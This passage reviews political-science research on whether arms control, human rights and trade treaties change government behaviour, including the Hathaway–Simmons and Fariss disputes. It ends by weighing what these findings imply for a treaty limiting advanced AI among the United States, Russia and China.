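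A 2005 dispute shows how much the choice of method matters. Beth Simmons, an American political scientist, had found that governments that accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting certain foreign payments were less likely to restrict them. Jana von Stein replied that the rule mostly screened governments, because those that accepted it were already inclined to comply. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, reanalysed the data with matching and found that the rule constrained governments as well as screening them.

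Security treaties have had less of this kind of study, but one important example is *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), in which Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu studied the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and tried to account for governments' existing preferences. They found that members were still less likely to seek nuclear weapons. The finding is encouraging about arms treaties in general, but it concerns countries that promised not to build nuclear weapons, not the great powers, which are allowed to keep theirs.

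### The dispute over human rights treaties

Hathaway (2002), in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, compared the records of 166 countries over nearly forty years on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation. Countries that had ratified treaties generally had somewhat better records than those that had not. But after she allowed for wealth, war, democracy and other influences, ratification often went with a worse record than expected. She found no treaty whose members reliably had better records, though fully democratic members tended to. In a piece for a wider audience, Hathaway noted that parties to the Convention against Torture, including China, had torture records almost indistinguishable on average from those of other countries.

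Hathaway's explanation was that a government can get credit for joining a treaty and then face less pressure to change. This works best where monitoring is weak, because nobody penalizes the government for breaking its promise. She did not claim to have proved that treaties cause abuse. She pointed out that abusive governments might be more eager to join, that outsiders might learn more about abuses in countries that had joined, and that a treaty might help over a longer period than she could measure.

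Simmons reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009). She argued that ratification improves practices on average because people use the treaties against their own governments, in courts and in political campaigns. To do so, they need both a motive and a realistic chance of success. As Simmons explains in *Reflections on Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2012), she therefore expected treaties to have little effect in stable democracies, where citizens already have most of the rights in question, or in stable autocracies, where citizens have every reason to demand those rights but hardly any means. She expected treaties to matter most in countries between the two, where the political future is still open.

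She backed the statistics with case studies, including campaigns against torture in Chile and Israel. She also ran a survey experiment in the United States and Colombia that avoided the selection problem. She asked well-informed people whether their government should limit psychological abuse of detainees even if this made intelligence harder to collect. Half of them, chosen at random, also read that their country had ratified a convention outlawing such abuse. The results suggested that people who knew of the commitment wanted their government to honour it. But the experiment measured only opinions, which a government can ignore.

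Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2007), in *Justice Lost!*, warned that treaties may fail in the most abusive countries, where people need them most. *Do international human rights treaties improve respect for human rights?* found that improvement was usually more likely in countries that were more democratic or had stronger links to international campaign groups. That finding conflicts with Simmons's view that treaties are likely to do little in stable democracies, but it supports her doubts about their effect in autocracies.

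Christopher Fariss, in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time* (2014), questioned the data that all these researchers had used. Most scores for torture and political killing come from the annual reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department, and Fariss argued that these monitors had become stricter. Moore, in *The Trajectory of Public Opinion about Torture*, summarises the argument as saying that monitors looked harder, looked in more places and counted more acts as abuse. For example, if a country's police tortured 1,000 prisoners in 1985 and 600 in 2005, but monitors learned of 200 in the first year and 300 in the second, reported torture would have risen by half while actual torture fell by 40 per cent.

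More countries joined human rights treaties as monitoring became stricter. In *The Changing Standard of Accountability* (2017), Fariss adjusted human rights scores for the stricter monitoring and found that countries that had ratified treaties respected human rights more, reversing the earlier result.

David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov objected in 2018 that Fariss's model gave too much weight to rare mass killings and too little to common abuses such as torture. They replaced the data on the common abuses with random numbers and got the same improving trend. Fariss replied that they had offered little evidence against either the improvement or the change in standards. After this dispute, Hathaway's negative result is much less secure, but the positive result depends on a contested model.

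A more recent study suggests that stronger legal wording is not enough to improve conduct. *Pursuing Environmental and Social Objectives through Trade Agreements* (Francois, 2024) examined more than 120 countries over several decades and distinguished enforceable promises from unenforceable ones. It compared countries with others whose earlier trends were similar, using a refinement of difference-in-differences. It found no evidence that clauses on labour or civil rights improved the conduct they covered, and mixed results for the environment. An AI rule attached to a trade agreement might therefore carry a penalty that no government wants to use, since suspending trade would also hurt its own exporters.

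### Averages and three great powers

A statistical average usually gives Iceland the same weight as China. If a treaty improved the conduct of 60 small states and had no effect on the United States, Russia or China, a study could correctly find that the treaty worked on average. That might be good enough for a ban on polluting fuel, but a limit on the most advanced AI would fail if either of the two leading countries ignored it.

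Three countries are also too few for a separate statistical analysis to reveal much about them. Suppose one great power joins an AI treaty, the other two stay out, and only the member behaves well. If exactly one of the three was always going to behave well, it would be the member one time in three by chance. With 20 comparable countries, ten of them members, a perfect match between membership and good behaviour would arise by chance only one time in 184,756. Researchers also cannot easily build a comparison group for the United States, because no mixture of other countries has its armed forces, its currency and its AI companies.

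The mechanisms that seem to make treaties work are also weaker in these three countries. Chinese and Russian citizens have little chance of enforcing a treaty at home. Americans have a better chance, but the Covenant is of little use to them in court. International courts can seldom hear a case against any of the three, and few governments can bear the consequences of punishing them. The result for trade probably applies best to these powers, because the United States and China can each hurt the other's economy and both have sometimes obeyed trade rulings. It applies less well to military AI, where a government may accept large economic losses to avoid falling behind a rival.

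For countries as unusual as the great powers, the timing of a single decision, such as the American missile test soon after the United States left the INF Treaty, can be better evidence of a treaty's effect than an average across many countries.
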